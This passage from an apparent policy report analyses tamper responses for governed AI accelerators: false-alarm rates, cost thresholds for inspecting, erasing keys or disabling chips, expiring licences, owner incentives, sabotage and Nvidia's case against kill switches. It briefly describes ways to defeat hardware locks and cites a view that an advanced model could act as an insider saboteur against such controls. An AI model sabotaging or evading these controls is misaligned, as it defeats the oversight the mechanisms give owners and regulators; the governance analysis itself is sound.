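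A pilot could produce better numbers if operators ran enclosures in report-only mode, investigated every alarm and carefully recorded its cause. When a tamper event halts Thales' PCIe module, the host computer shows only a failed connection until a restart, and the usual commands then show only the latest event. An operator relying on this information could mistake a tamper alarm for an ordinary hardware fault, or miss the first of several alarms.

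### When a whole hall alarms at once

The calculations so far treat each enclosure's false alarms as independent. That is reasonable for a cracked conductor or a technician's mistake, but accelerators in the same hall share power and cooling, so a single fault can affect thousands of them.

Suppose a hall has 10,000 accelerators, and each independently raises a false alarm once every 1,000 years on average. The hall would average ten false alarms a year. If a cooling failure also tripped every sensor once a decade, it would cause 10,000 more false alarms in a single day, which averages out to 1,000 a year. Bench tests of individual enclosures would miss this risk. A team that could inspect 100 enclosures a day would need more than three months to inspect them all.

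A cooling failure might expose the sensors to high temperatures. On 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, and press reports put the temperature inside at more than 100 °F (38 °C). The data centre hosts the trading systems of CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, and trading stopped for about ten hours.

Air at 38 °C would be within the 40 °C operating limit for IBM's card. It's also far below the card's 83 °C reset threshold, although the card's own heat would reduce that margin. A security module might therefore have survived the incident without erasing anything, if the air around it didn't get much hotter.

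If the coolant stopped in a hall full of accelerators, the sensors would first detect a rapid rise in temperature. The accelerators would then slow down or shut off, and operators might cut the power to protect them. If they did, the enclosures would switch to their batteries and the status signals would stop. When the cooling returned, the temperature might fall quickly enough to trip the rate sensors again. A tamper system that could tolerate each of these changes separately might still raise a false alarm when they came together.

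Training can disturb many chips at once. Meta reported that tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power use at the same moment, for instance while waiting to save the model's progress, and that this could change the data centre's consumption by tens of megawatts. Sensors that respond to sudden changes in power or temperature could therefore raise false alarms across a cluster even when nothing has failed.

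Devices may also raise false alarms together for reasons unrelated to the building. Batteries from one production batch, installed in the same month, may run down at the same time. IBM's module treats an attempt to change its tamper controller's configuration as a hard tamper. If an accelerator enclosure had the same rule, a badly prepared software update could trip every device that received it. An operator would need to update devices in small groups and wait between groups.

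If all 10,000 enclosures in a hall report rising temperatures within a minute, the cause is more likely to be a cooling failure than simultaneous break-ins. But an attacker could open a few enclosures during a real cooling failure, or cause one to hide the break-ins. The verifier would still have to check for broken meshes and examine at least a random sample of the other enclosures.

### How to reduce false alarms, and what it costs

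Wider thresholds are the simplest remedy, and they're most useful when the designer can separate a reversible response from an irreversible one. Between −38 °C and 0 °C, IBM's module stops working but keeps its keys, so an unusually cold room doesn't ruin it. However, an attacker could also hold the module at −20 °C indefinitely. They would still have to get through the mesh, but any memory they reached would retain its data longer in the cold.

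Requiring several sensors to agree can reduce false alarms much further. Suppose an enclosure has three sensors, each with a 1% chance of firing after a hard knock in transit and a 95% chance of detecting a real intrusion. If the sensors fail independently, the overall false alarm and detection rates depend heavily on how many sensors must agree.

| Rule for an alarm | False alarms per 10,000 knocks | Intrusions detected | Sensors an attacker must disable |
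|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 297 | 99.99% | Three |
| Two of three | 3 | 99.3% | Two |
| All three | 0.01 | 85.7% | One |

In this example, requiring two out of three sensors to agree removes about 99% of the false alarms and misses few intrusions. But Petrie and Aarne want each sensor to be able to trigger the response alone. This is the first rule, which produces the most false alarms.

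The example also assumes that any intrusion disturbs all three sensors. A fine drill might break the mesh without affecting the temperature or the radio reflections, so a system that requires different kinds of sensor to agree could miss the attack. Using three sensors of the same kind in the same place avoids this and still filters out a single faulty sensor. However, a cooling failure could still cause a false alarm, because all three thermometers would correctly measure the high temperature.

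Some modules have a **transport mode** for shipping. The Luna T7 has a command that erases one of its master keys before shipping and disables operations that use the user's keys. On arrival, a recovery command rebuilds the master key, and the owner can require part of the data needed to rebuild it to come from a separate physical token. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* says that the Luna PCIe module's firmware continues periodic checks in its own transport mode and can still raise alarms.

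A governed chip could travel without its boot key and with any destructive response switched off. A knock in transit then couldn't trigger that response, and a smuggler would receive hardware that couldn't start. A regulator could hold the key until an inspector confirmed that the chip had arrived. The chip would be less protected on the journey, so the enclosure would still need to record an intrusion or show visible damage, and somebody would have to check for signs of tampering before restoring the key.

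A **confirmation delay** makes the system wait to see whether a strange reading persists. Vibration might break a loose connection in the mesh for a few milliseconds, and a 100-millisecond delay would filter that out. A drill advancing at one millimetre per second would move only a tenth of a millimetre in that time, but a ten-second delay would let it move a centimetre, which might be enough to reach a circuit board.

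Even the shorter delay is sometimes too long for voltage sensors. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which a precisely timed voltage glitch makes a chip accept firmware without a valid signature. Such a glitch can last less than a microsecond, so a system that waited 100 milliseconds would ignore it. Smoothing the power supply inside the enclosure would be safer than delaying the alarm.

For slower changes, the chip could stop computing at once but wait before erasing anything, as IBM's module does in a moderately hot or cold room. The owner would lose computing time each time, and a cooling fault could still stop a whole cluster. But the keys would survive if the temperature returned to normal, and the mesh could still trigger immediate erasure while the chip waited.

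## What an error costs and how sure the system must be before it acts

Some false alarms are unavoidable, so a designer has to decide how likely a real attack must be before the hardware responds. That threshold depends on how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false. A weak suspicion may justify sending an inspector but not destroying an expensive chip.

Let *C* be the cost of responding to a false alarm, *L* the harm that the response averts when the alarm is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. If the hardware responds to many similar alarms, a fraction *p* of the responses each save *L*, and the other 1 − *p* each waste *C*. Responding pays when the savings exceed the waste:

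*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If responding to a real attack prevents as much harm as responding to a false alarm causes, the chip should respond only when the alarm is more likely real than false. If it prevents 99 times as much, a 1% chance that the alarm is real is enough. The hardware may have only milliseconds to respond, so the designer has to apply this rule in advance, using the share of such alarms that are likely to be real.

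### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 accelerators that cost $40,000 each. Each accelerator has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. Attackers open one enclosure a year, and the sensors detect 90% of attacks. On average, the fleet has 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a year, so the chance that an alarm is real is 0.9/100.9, or about 0.9%.

If every alarm permanently disables an accelerator, false alarms waste 100 × $40,000 = $4 million a year. Disabling accelerators stops 0.9 attacks a year, so it pays only if stopping an attack prevents more than $4 million/0.9, or about $4.4 million, in losses. This matches the formula, since *C*/(*C* + *L*) is about 0.9% when *C* is $40,000 and *L* is $4.4 million.

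Whether an attack does that much harm depends on what the attacker gets. Stealing the weights of a leading model could easily do more, while freeing one accelerator from a usage limit would probably do much less. The harm that disablement must avert also depends on the assumed attack rate, and with one attack a decade it would be about $44 million per attack.

If one cooling fault set off tamper alarms on 10,000 accelerators and they all disabled themselves, the owner would lose $400 million, as much as in a century of independent false alarms. Even if one of those 10,000 alarms were real, disabling all the chips would be worthwhile only if stopping that attack averted about $400 million of harm.

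Newer accelerators cost more than $40,000. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. At that price, the independent false alarms waste $5.5 million a year, disabling chips has to prevent about $6.1 million in harm per attack to be worthwhile, and the cooling fault costs $550 million.

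The loss is larger if the response ruins more than the GPU. Morgan Stanley estimates that a complete rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs $7.8 million, or about $108,000 per GPU. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated $9.1 million because it expected memory prices to keep rising, according to *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site. Neither figure is a price published by Nvidia.

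The value at risk also falls as the chip ages. An owner who writes off a $55,000 accelerator evenly over five years values it at $22,000 after three years. A threshold that suits a new chip is therefore too cautious for an old one, unless replacements are scarce.

Petrie and Aarne guess that a governance mechanism becomes a significant burden once it adds 1–2% to costs in typical conditions, or 5% if regulations require it, which is a rough guide to what owners might tolerate. Independent false alarms would stay within those limits, destroying about 0.5% of the fleet over five years. But 100,000 accelerators would fill ten halls of 10,000, and if each hall had one such cooling fault a decade, the fleet would lose about 10% of its accelerators a year.

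### What it costs to erase keys or send an inspector

Nobody has published what it costs to inspect an accelerator after an alarm or to re-provision it with new keys, so the figures here are assumptions: $500 for an inspection and $3,000 for re-provisioning. The $3,000 consists of $2,400 for inspection, transport and new keys, and $600 for a week out of service.

The $600 comes from Bernstein's estimates. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $47.3 billion and holds 3,557 racks. Writing off that cost over six years comes to about $31,000 per GPU per year, or $85 a day.

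| Response to every alarm | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 100 false alarms a year | Harm it must avert per attack | Cost if a cooling fault trips 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and inspect | $500 | $50,000 | $56,000 | $5 million |
| Erase keys and re-provision | $3,000 | $300,000 | $333,000 | $30 million |
| Disable permanently | $55,000 | $5.5 million | $6.1 million | $550 million |

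The $30 million estimate is based on every accelerator getting new keys within a week. If the issuer could process only 100 a day, the average accelerator would wait about 50 days, and the total would rise to roughly $66 million. Inspections could cost less than the amount in the table if the verifier examined only a random sample. Inspecting 300 of the 10,000 accelerators would cost $150,000 and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one opened enclosure if attackers had opened 1% of them.

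The table compares each response with doing nothing, but a designer considering disablement could erase the keys instead. Disablement costs $52,000 more per false alarm than erasure, or $5.2 million more a year. It therefore has to avert about $5.8 million more harm per attack than erasure would. If erasure already prevents 95% of the harm, disablement can prevent at most the remaining 5%, so it is worthwhile only when an attack would do more than about $116 million of harm.

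These figures exclude the cost of idling other accelerators. When one chip stops during a large training run, the rest may have to wait while software restarts the job. By Bernstein's figures, an idle GPU costs about $3.50 an hour, so stopping 16,000 of them for an hour costs about $56,000, as much as a new Rubin GPU. This cost is the same whether the chip locks, restarts without its boot key or destroys itself. Reporting the tampering or erasing only the attestation key avoids it.

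If 0.1% of accelerators raised a false alarm each year, though, a 16,000-accelerator cluster would have only about 16 such interruptions a year. Meta's Llama 3 run had interruptions at a rate of more than 3,000 a year. Temporary locks would therefore add about 0.5% to the interruptions operators already manage, unless a shared fault locked every accelerator in the hall.

### Matching the response to the alarm

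Cheap responses need less evidence than expensive ones. If each response would avert $1 million of harm, the formula justifies inspecting the chip when the chance of an attack exceeds 0.05%, erasing its keys above 0.3%, and permanently disabling it above 5.2%. An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being a real attack therefore justifies inspecting the chip and erasing its keys, but not disabling it.

Alarms also differ in how likely they are to be real. Suppose 95 of the 100 false alarms come from temperature or voltage sensors and five from a broken mesh. Of the 0.9 attacks the sensors detect each year, 0.8 break the mesh and 0.1 disturb only the temperature or voltage. A mesh alarm then has about a 14% chance of being real, and any other alarm about 0.1%. Unusual heat would justify an inspection, while a broken mesh would justify erasing the keys at once.

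A 14% chance of an attack exceeds the 5.2% threshold for permanently disabling the chip, but that threshold assumes the keys haven't already been erased. If erasing them averts 95% of the $1 million loss, disabling the chip as well averts at most another $50,000, and it costs another $52,000 when the alarm is false. The chance of an attack would have to exceed 51% to justify the extra step.

More evidence could raise the probability that far. An enclosure might have a second mesh closer to the chip. Once the outer mesh has broken, the inner mesh might be 20 times as likely to break too in an attack as in a false alarm. If both broke, the chance of an attack would then rise from 14% to about 76%. A staged design could therefore report unusual heat, erase keys when the outer mesh breaks, and disable the chip only when the inner mesh breaks too. Between reporting and erasing, it could temporarily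 lock the accelerator while it gathered more evidence, provided the lock kept the keys safe.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, already responds to alerts in stages. Its *Alert Handler Technical Specification* recommends putting alerts with similar risks, security importance and false-alarm rates in the same class. Each of the four classes has its own counter and timer. The main processor gets the first chance to handle an alert. If too many alerts accumulate or the processor doesn't respond in time, separate hardware escalates the response, so an attacker can't stop it just by disabling the processor.

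OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module* describes the shutdown sequence for the project's first chips. The hardware sends the processor an urgent interrupt, wipes secrets, disables the cryptographic functions and then resets the chip. The suggested settings allow ten clock cycles for wiping secrets and another ten for disabling the cryptographic functions. At 100 million cycles a second, those two stages would take a fifth of a microsecond together, so a staged response needn't give an attacker much time. The suggested policy starts this sequence for serious faults and intrusions but not for lesser malfunctions or recoverable errors.

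Microchip's PolarFire chips, whose logic customers can reconfigure, let the customer choose among separate responses. Microchip's *6.7.3 Tamper Response* lists four in all, which a customer's own sensors can also trigger. Two last only as long as the customer's design keeps the relevant signal on:

- **Security lockdown** makes the chip refuse all programming commands. Microchip's *6.7.3.2 Security Lockdown* explains that the customer's normal settings return afterwards, but anyone who had unlocked the chip with a passcode has to enter it again.
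- **I/O disable** cuts off the ordinary input and output pins. Microchip's *6.7.3.1 I/O Disable* warns that it doesn't stop the transceivers, which the designer has to reset separately.

An accelerator would need something closer to I/O disable, since blocking new programming might not stop a workload that was already running. The disable would also have to cover the accelerator's fast connections to other accelerators.

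PolarFire's zeroization is a separate response with two modes. According to Microchip's *6.7.3.4 Zeroization*, "Like New" destroys the customer's data and keys but leaves a chip that the customer can program again. "Non Recoverable" also destroys the factory keys and the device's certificate, and nobody can use the chip again. By the threshold rule, the irreversible mode needs stronger evidence, but it is the default if the customer never configures the tamper settings.

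Once zeroization starts, a reset or power cut can't cancel it, because the chip sets a flag at the beginning, checks it at every start-up and finishes the erasure if necessary. But an attacker who cuts the power and never restarts the chip could try to read whatever remains. When the erasure is complete, the chip can produce a certificate containing its serial number and a digest of the erased memory. A verifier of a governed chip could use such a certificate to confirm that the keys were gone.

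### Locks that close unless somebody renews them

If an accelerator runs on an expiring licence, the issuer can lock it temporarily after an alarm by refusing to renew the licence, without sending a stop instruction. Kulp and colleagues proposed such licences for AI chips in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence for a set amount of computation, a meter that counts how much the chip has used, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

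The issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature. Each licence names one device and won't work on another. It also carries a number that increases with each renewal, and the chip rejects old numbers to prevent reuse. O'Gara and colleagues report that Petrie favours counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly reflect how much computation the chip has done.

Some commercial hardware already uses operating licences (CNAS, 2024). Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie's earlier proposal, argues that existing AI chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year through a firmware update.

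With a seven-day licence, an attacker could complete about 13% of a 54-day training run after an alarm. A one-hour licence would leave the attacker little time, but an ordinary network failure could then stop the whole fleet.

Firmware licensing also relies on a few security checks that a skilled attacker might bypass. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small locks into each new chip. Each lock, which he calls a security block, controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or passing data between parts of the chip. It works as follows:

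1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The owner passes the number to the authoriser, which signs a licence for that number alone.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. Each authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the operation it controls.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. The main design stores only public keys, so attackers have no secret to extract. They would instead have to disable the locks without damaging the neighbouring circuits.

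Petrie's paper first requires an attacker to defeat every lock, but later only a majority. The difference could decide whether an attack succeeds. An attack with an independent 90% chance of defeating each lock would have practically no chance of defeating all 1,000 on a chip, but would almost certainly defeat most of them. Software might then avoid the parts of the chip that still didn't work. Petrie proposes auditing the layout so that several locks control every path. His proposal is a paper design, and he reports no tests on a manufactured chip.

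Petrie suggests that a block in an embedded off-switch could reset its allowance to zero when it detects a voltage or laser attack. After a false alarm, the owner would need a new licence and face a short interruption, but would not lose a $55,000 accelerator. If such resets were common, though, an attacker could trigger them deliberately to disrupt the owner's work.

An ordinary power cut would also clear the allowances. If each accelerator had 1,000 blocks, restarting a hall of 10,000 accelerators would take ten million licences. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that operators have time to restore a lost connection, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a chip that has lost power needs a new licence before it can do any work, however long the old one had left.

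A temporary lock could become permanent if the authoriser lost all its signing keys. For the example fleet, that would cost $5.5 billion. Even a one-in-1,000 annual chance of this would mean an expected loss of $5.5 million a year, the same as destroying 100 accelerators a year through false alarms. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. To limit the damage if keys are stolen, he suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

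Withholding a licence also avoids the need for a remote destruction command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the tamper response completely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This would protect owners from sabotage. Officials who had reviewed the evidence couldn't order the chip to destroy itself either, but they could refuse to renew its licence.

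### When waiting costs too much

A staged response spares chips after false alarms but may give a real attacker time to get past the next stage. In the example, inspecting chips instead of disabling them saves about $5.45 million a year. If a successful attack would do $10 million of harm, inspecting first is worthwhile as long as the delay lets through fewer than about 60% of the attackers that immediate disabling would have stopped. If it would do $1 billion of harm, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An inspection that takes a day is unlikely to meet that lower limit against a skilled attacker, so the hardware should at least erase its keys before the inspection.

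Erasure may not be enough when the possible harm is extremely large. If an attack could do $1 trillion of harm and immediate disablement would prevent it, then under the formula, destroying a $55,000 chip is justified once the chance of an attack reaches one in 18 million. Almost any unusual sensor reading might meet that threshold. If disablement had even a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding where erasure failed, it would avert an extra $100 million of harm per attack on average, far more than the extra $5.8 million it has to avert.

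Nobody can reliably tell whether the figures of $1 trillion and one in 10,000 are right. When the harm is this uncertain, the formula's result mostly reflects the designer's assumptions. It may be more practical to agree on how many accelerators the fleet can lose to false alarms each year and how much time an attacker can have, then look for a design that meets both limits. If none does, the parties have to decide openly which limit to relax.

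The calculation also changes if a state seizes a data centre and openly starts breaking enclosures, because almost every alarm from a broken mesh is then real. If an alarm has a 99% chance of being real, disabling a $55,000 accelerator is worthwhile when it would avert more than about $560 of harm from a real attack. But the chip has to detect the seizure without a command from outside. A missing licence could provide some of the evidence. For example, a chip could erase its keys as soon as the outer mesh broke, but destroy itself only if the inner mesh also broke and it had received no valid licence for 30 days. This would spare an owner who had only lost a network connection, but it would also give an attacker up to a month to find a way to disable the destructive response.

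## How owners and attackers would react to each response

The calculations so far use fixed rates of false alarms and attacks, but both rates depend partly on how owners and attackers react to the chip's response. An owner who doesn't want to break any AI rules may still want to disable a sensor that could destroy a working accelerator, and an attacker may want to set that sensor off.

### What an honest owner gains by silencing a sensor

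Suppose an accelerator is worth *V* and has a probability *f* of a false alarm each year. If every alarm permanently disables the chip, false alarms cost the owner *f* × *V* a year on average. Silencing the sensor avoids that cost but risks a penalty *P*, with a probability *q* of detection each year. It therefore pays unless

*q* × *P* > *f* × *V*.

With *f* = 0.1% and *V* = $40,000, the right-hand side is $40 a year per chip. If the chance of detection is 5%, any penalty above $800 would deter the owner from silencing the sensor. Silencing it would save the owner at most $200 per chip over five years, so paying a technician $300 to do it would lose money even if nobody ever checked.

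Shared faults make the temptation much stronger. If a cooling failure also trips every sensor in the hall once a decade, *f* rises to 10.1% and the owner expects to lose $4,040 a year per chip. The table shows how a milder response would change this calculation, with the same assumed costs for inspection and new keys as in the fleet example. The penalties are the minimum needed at a 5% chance of detection.

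| What follows a false alarm | Yearly cost per chip, independent alarms only | Penalty needed | Yearly cost per chip with a hall-wide fault once a decade | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | $0.50 | $10 | $50.50 | $1,010 |
| Key erasure and re-provisioning | $3 | $60 | $303 | $6,060 |
| Permanent disablement, with 90% compensation | $4 | $80 | $404 | $8,080 |
| Permanent disablement, no compensation | $40 | $800 | $4,040 | $80,800 |

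The chance of detection could be well above 5%, since missing status signals may reveal a silenced sensor. If the chance were 50%, the largest penalty in the table would fall from $80,800 to $8,080.

Compensation reduces the temptation about as much as switching to key erasure, but paying too much gives owners a reason to cause false alarms. If a scheme pays the original price of $40,000 for a three-year-old accelerator that is now worth $16,000, the owner gains $24,000 from each false alarm. Paying the current value removes that gain, though it may not satisfy an owner who has to wait months for a replacement.

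Insurance works in a similar way. An insurer that pays all but the first $4,000 of each loss would expect to pay out $36 a year per chip, and might charge $45. Once the owner has paid the premium, silencing the sensor saves only about $4 a year, unless the insurer gives discounts to owners with few alarms. But insurers might refuse to cover the loss owners most need to insure, a fault that could destroy 10,000 accelerators at once.

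Owners can also buy different hardware. At $4,040 a year, the loss adds up to about half the accelerator's price over five years, so a buyer with a choice would probably avoid chips that destroy themselves.

### Manufacturers and looser thresholds

If the manufacturer has to replace every accelerator that a false alarm destroys, the owner has less reason to silence the sensors, but the manufacturer has a reason to make them less sensitive. For the fleet of 100,000, replacing 100 accelerators a year costs $4 million. Suppose wider thresholds would halve the number of false alarms but cut the share of attacks detected from 90% to 80%. The manufacturer would save $2 million a year, or $20 million over ten years. With one attack a year, the sensors would miss one more attack in those ten years on average, so society would gain from the change only if stopping that attack would have averted less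 than $20 million of harm. The manufacturer probably wouldn't bear that harm, so it would have a reason to widen the thresholds even if the harm were greater.

Uber made a comparable choice with its self-driving test cars. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before it would brake hard. In March 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software had detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then begun its one-second wait. Uber later removed the delay.

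A regulator could counter the incentive by having someone else test the sensors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, including checking whether tampering triggers self-disablement. For a fleet of 100,000, the sample would be 100 devices. If the tests destroy them, the loss would cost as much as a year of false alarms.

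Factory tests wouldn't catch a manufacturer that later loosened the sensor thresholds through a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne want governed chips to accept updates to their rules only when enough of the parties named in advance approve them. The same requirement could apply to threshold changes.

### Alarms that nobody investigates

In the fleet example, fewer than 1% of alarms are real, so an operator who dismisses all of them is right more than 99% of the time. Hospitals have a similar problem. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that an estimated 85–99% of alarms from medical devices needed no clinical action, and that staff could become desensitised to them. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal.

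A technician who has traced 100 alarms to loose cables might barely check the next one. If the sensors detect 90% of attacks but staff properly investigate only half the alarms, the verifier learns of 45% of attacks. Poorly investigated alarms matter most when the chip only reports tampering, because erasure and disablement don't depend on anyone investigating.

The verifier could keep staff alert with unannounced tests, much as airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If inspectors secretly opened 20 enclosures a year, about one alarm in six would come from a real opening, and the verifier could see how many of those openings the operator reported. If the chips permanently disabled themselves when they detected tampering, the same tests would destroy $800,000 worth of accelerators a year.

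### Tachographs, meters and case switches

European truck owners already have to carry a tachograph, a device that collects evidence against them. It records speed and driving time so that inspectors can check whether drivers have taken their breaks, and approved workshops seal its sensor. The tachograph doesn't stop the truck, just as a governed chip that only reports tampering would keep running.

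Truck owners have a strong incentive to cheat. The European Commission (2011) put staff costs at 30–40% of a haulier's operating costs, so a company whose drivers ignore the limits on driving time can undercut its competitors. The Commission assumed, rather than measured, that 2% of the fleet was breaking the tachograph rules.

Police checks give a lower figure. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) reports that in one week of February 2021, officers found 796 manipulated tachographs among 329,429 trucks and buses, or about 0.24%. In October 2020, they found 321 among 206,304 trucks, or about 0.16%. Neither figure includes manipulation that officers missed, and the increase could partly reflect better detection. The European Parliament notes that manipulation has risen relative to other offences found at the roadside.

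Penalties and inspection rates help explain why cheating continues. In the Commission's 2011 comparison, fines for the most serious offences ranged from about €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. According to EU Monitor, inspectors checked 6.3% of drivers' working days in 2015–2016, 5.4% in 2017–2018 and 4.5% in the following period. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) reports that the number of vehicles checked at the roadside then fell by another 13%.

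If every check exposed any manipulation that day, a 4.5% chance of a check would make the expected fine for a day's cheating about €2.60 at the Maltese rate and €225 at the €5,000 rate. These estimates are rough because the fines and inspection rates come from different years, but a haulier could easily gain more than €2.60 from an extra hour of driving. Some countries could also stop the truck, much like temporarily locking a chip, but only 15 member states explicitly provided for this in their laws.

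The workshops that seal the devices had conflicts of interest too. The European Commission reported that an estimated 30% of workshops for the older, analogue tachographs had been involved in fraud, and that officials tried to exclude those workshops when approving workshops for digital tachographs. Some transport companies owned the workshops that calibrated their tachographs. Dutch inspectors responded with random checks, making a workshop repeat a calibration it had just finished. A verifier could similarly re-examine a random sample of the accelerators an inspection centre had just cleared.

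Some honest owners put seals on new devices that didn't need any, to avoid being fined by poorly informed officers. This made real fraud harder to spot. An accelerator owner who feared unfair penalties might likewise hide an innocent fault from inspectors.

Electricity customers also have a motive to tamper, since an altered meter lowers every later bill. In 2010 the FBI investigated altered smart meters in Puerto Rico, a case the journalist Brian Krebs made public in 2012. The FBI believed that utility employees and former employees of the manufacturer were altering the meters, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one. The utility's losses could have reached an estimated $400 million a year. Accelerator owners might find insiders just as useful, since insiders know how the protection works.

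Owners usually face no penalty for silencing the alarm from a switch that detects an open server case. They can often turn the switch off in the firmware settings, and some Dell computers have a silent mode that records an opening without displaying a warning. These examples are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because there is no count of how many owners leave case switches off. But if *q* × *P* is zero, even a minor nuisance gives an owner enough reason to turn a sensor off.

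### Innocent excuses

Frequent false alarms also give cheats an excuse. The Commission attributed about 40% of tachograph fraud to misuse of driver cards, and drivers could get extra cards by reporting their first one lost or stolen. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem" in which a government makes some accelerators disappear and plausibly claims to have lost them.

Owners who tamper could also blame the alarms on shipping damage. Suppose 1% of accelerators raise a false alarm in transit, and each owner receives 1,000 of them. An honest owner would have ten alarms on average, but about one honest owner in five would have 13 or more, so a cheat who opened three accelerators and blamed the courier would not stand out. Opening ten would bring the total to about 20, which only one honest owner in 300 would reach by chance. Counting the alarms blamed on shipping can therefore expose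 large-scale cheating but not the theft of one key, and a single rough journey could set off enough alarms to make an honest owner look guilty.

A cheating owner gains most from an excuse when the chip only reports tampering, because the chip keeps working if the verifier accepts the excuse. If the chip has erased its keys, the owner must also persuade an inspector to restore them. If the chip has disabled itself, a good excuse can get the owner compensation but not a working accelerator. For missing chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest withholding operating licences, so the verifier doesn't have to decide whether the owner is lying.

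### Setting off the response on purpose

The more damage a response does, the more useful it is to a saboteur. Setting off every sensor in a hall of 10,000 accelerators would do $400 million in damage if the chips disabled themselves and about $30 million if they erased their keys, the same as the cooling fault in the fleet example.

A criminal could also use the threat to demand a ransom. If the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the criminal will carry out the threat, and trusts that paying will end the matter, any ransom below $40 million is cheaper than the expected loss from disablement. With key erasure, the limit falls to $3 million.

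A rival state might care more about causing delay than financial loss, since a country that loses its accelerators may wait months for new ones. The attack could also look like an ordinary cooling failure, which would make retaliation less likely. The saboteur may also be the AI itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals because they plan for unauthorised people but not for an advanced model acting as an insider.

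Reporting gives a saboteur the least opportunity to do harm, but a rival could still set off tamper alarms in another country's data centres to make that country appear to be cheating. Inspectors might find every enclosure intact, but this would help the accused country only if other governments waited for the inspection results before responding.

The governing party could also misuse the response. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that the ability to track and remotely disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares it to the American F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence. An ally that already worries about those dependencies has good reason to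 object to a kill switch in its AI chips.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The best-known objection to disabling chips comes from NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips. The company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025 under the name of its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned the company the week before over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, while American legislators were proposing to require location checks.

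NVIDIA's main argument is that a built-in way to disable a chip is a security vulnerability, whatever its purpose, and hackers will look for it. Good security relies on several layers of protection so that no single failure can shut down a system, but a kill switch creates such a point of failure. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. It would be strange for the same governments to require a new flaw, especially one in hardware, which a patch may not fix.

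A stolen command could also endanger people who have nothing to do with AI, because Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. One successful command to all 100,000 accelerators in the example fleet would destroy as many as independent false alarms would in 1,000 years.

NVIDIA also argues that customers would stop trusting American technology. It rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because that feature is optional and the phone's user controls it. It instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A foreign government could reasonably refuse to build hospitals or research centres around hardware with a kill switch, even if the United States never used it.

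NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the scheme failed. The example supports NVIDIA's point about trust, but the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This is more like an owner escaping a governance mechanism than a hacker taking one over.

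NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips abroad, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. The company accepts some reporting, since it now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed the penalties for refusing, so outsiders can't estimate how strongly the rule deters cheating.

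### Local triggers, shared control and reversible locks

NVIDIA objects to controls that can disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. An automatic tamper response doesn't need a remote command, and the manufacturer can tell buyers how it works. If the response is separate from the processor that handles outside communication, as some designers propose, a hacker has no remote command to hijack. IBM has for years sold security modules that respond to tampering automatically, although their owners want the protection.

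Local triggers don't remove the danger entirely. Many data centres manage their cooling and power over a network, so a remote attacker might still be able to affect the sensors. An attacker who could change the thresholds through a firmware update could also make normal operation look like tampering. A designer could permanently set the thresholds for the most destructive responses in hardware, but then nobody could correct a bad setting.

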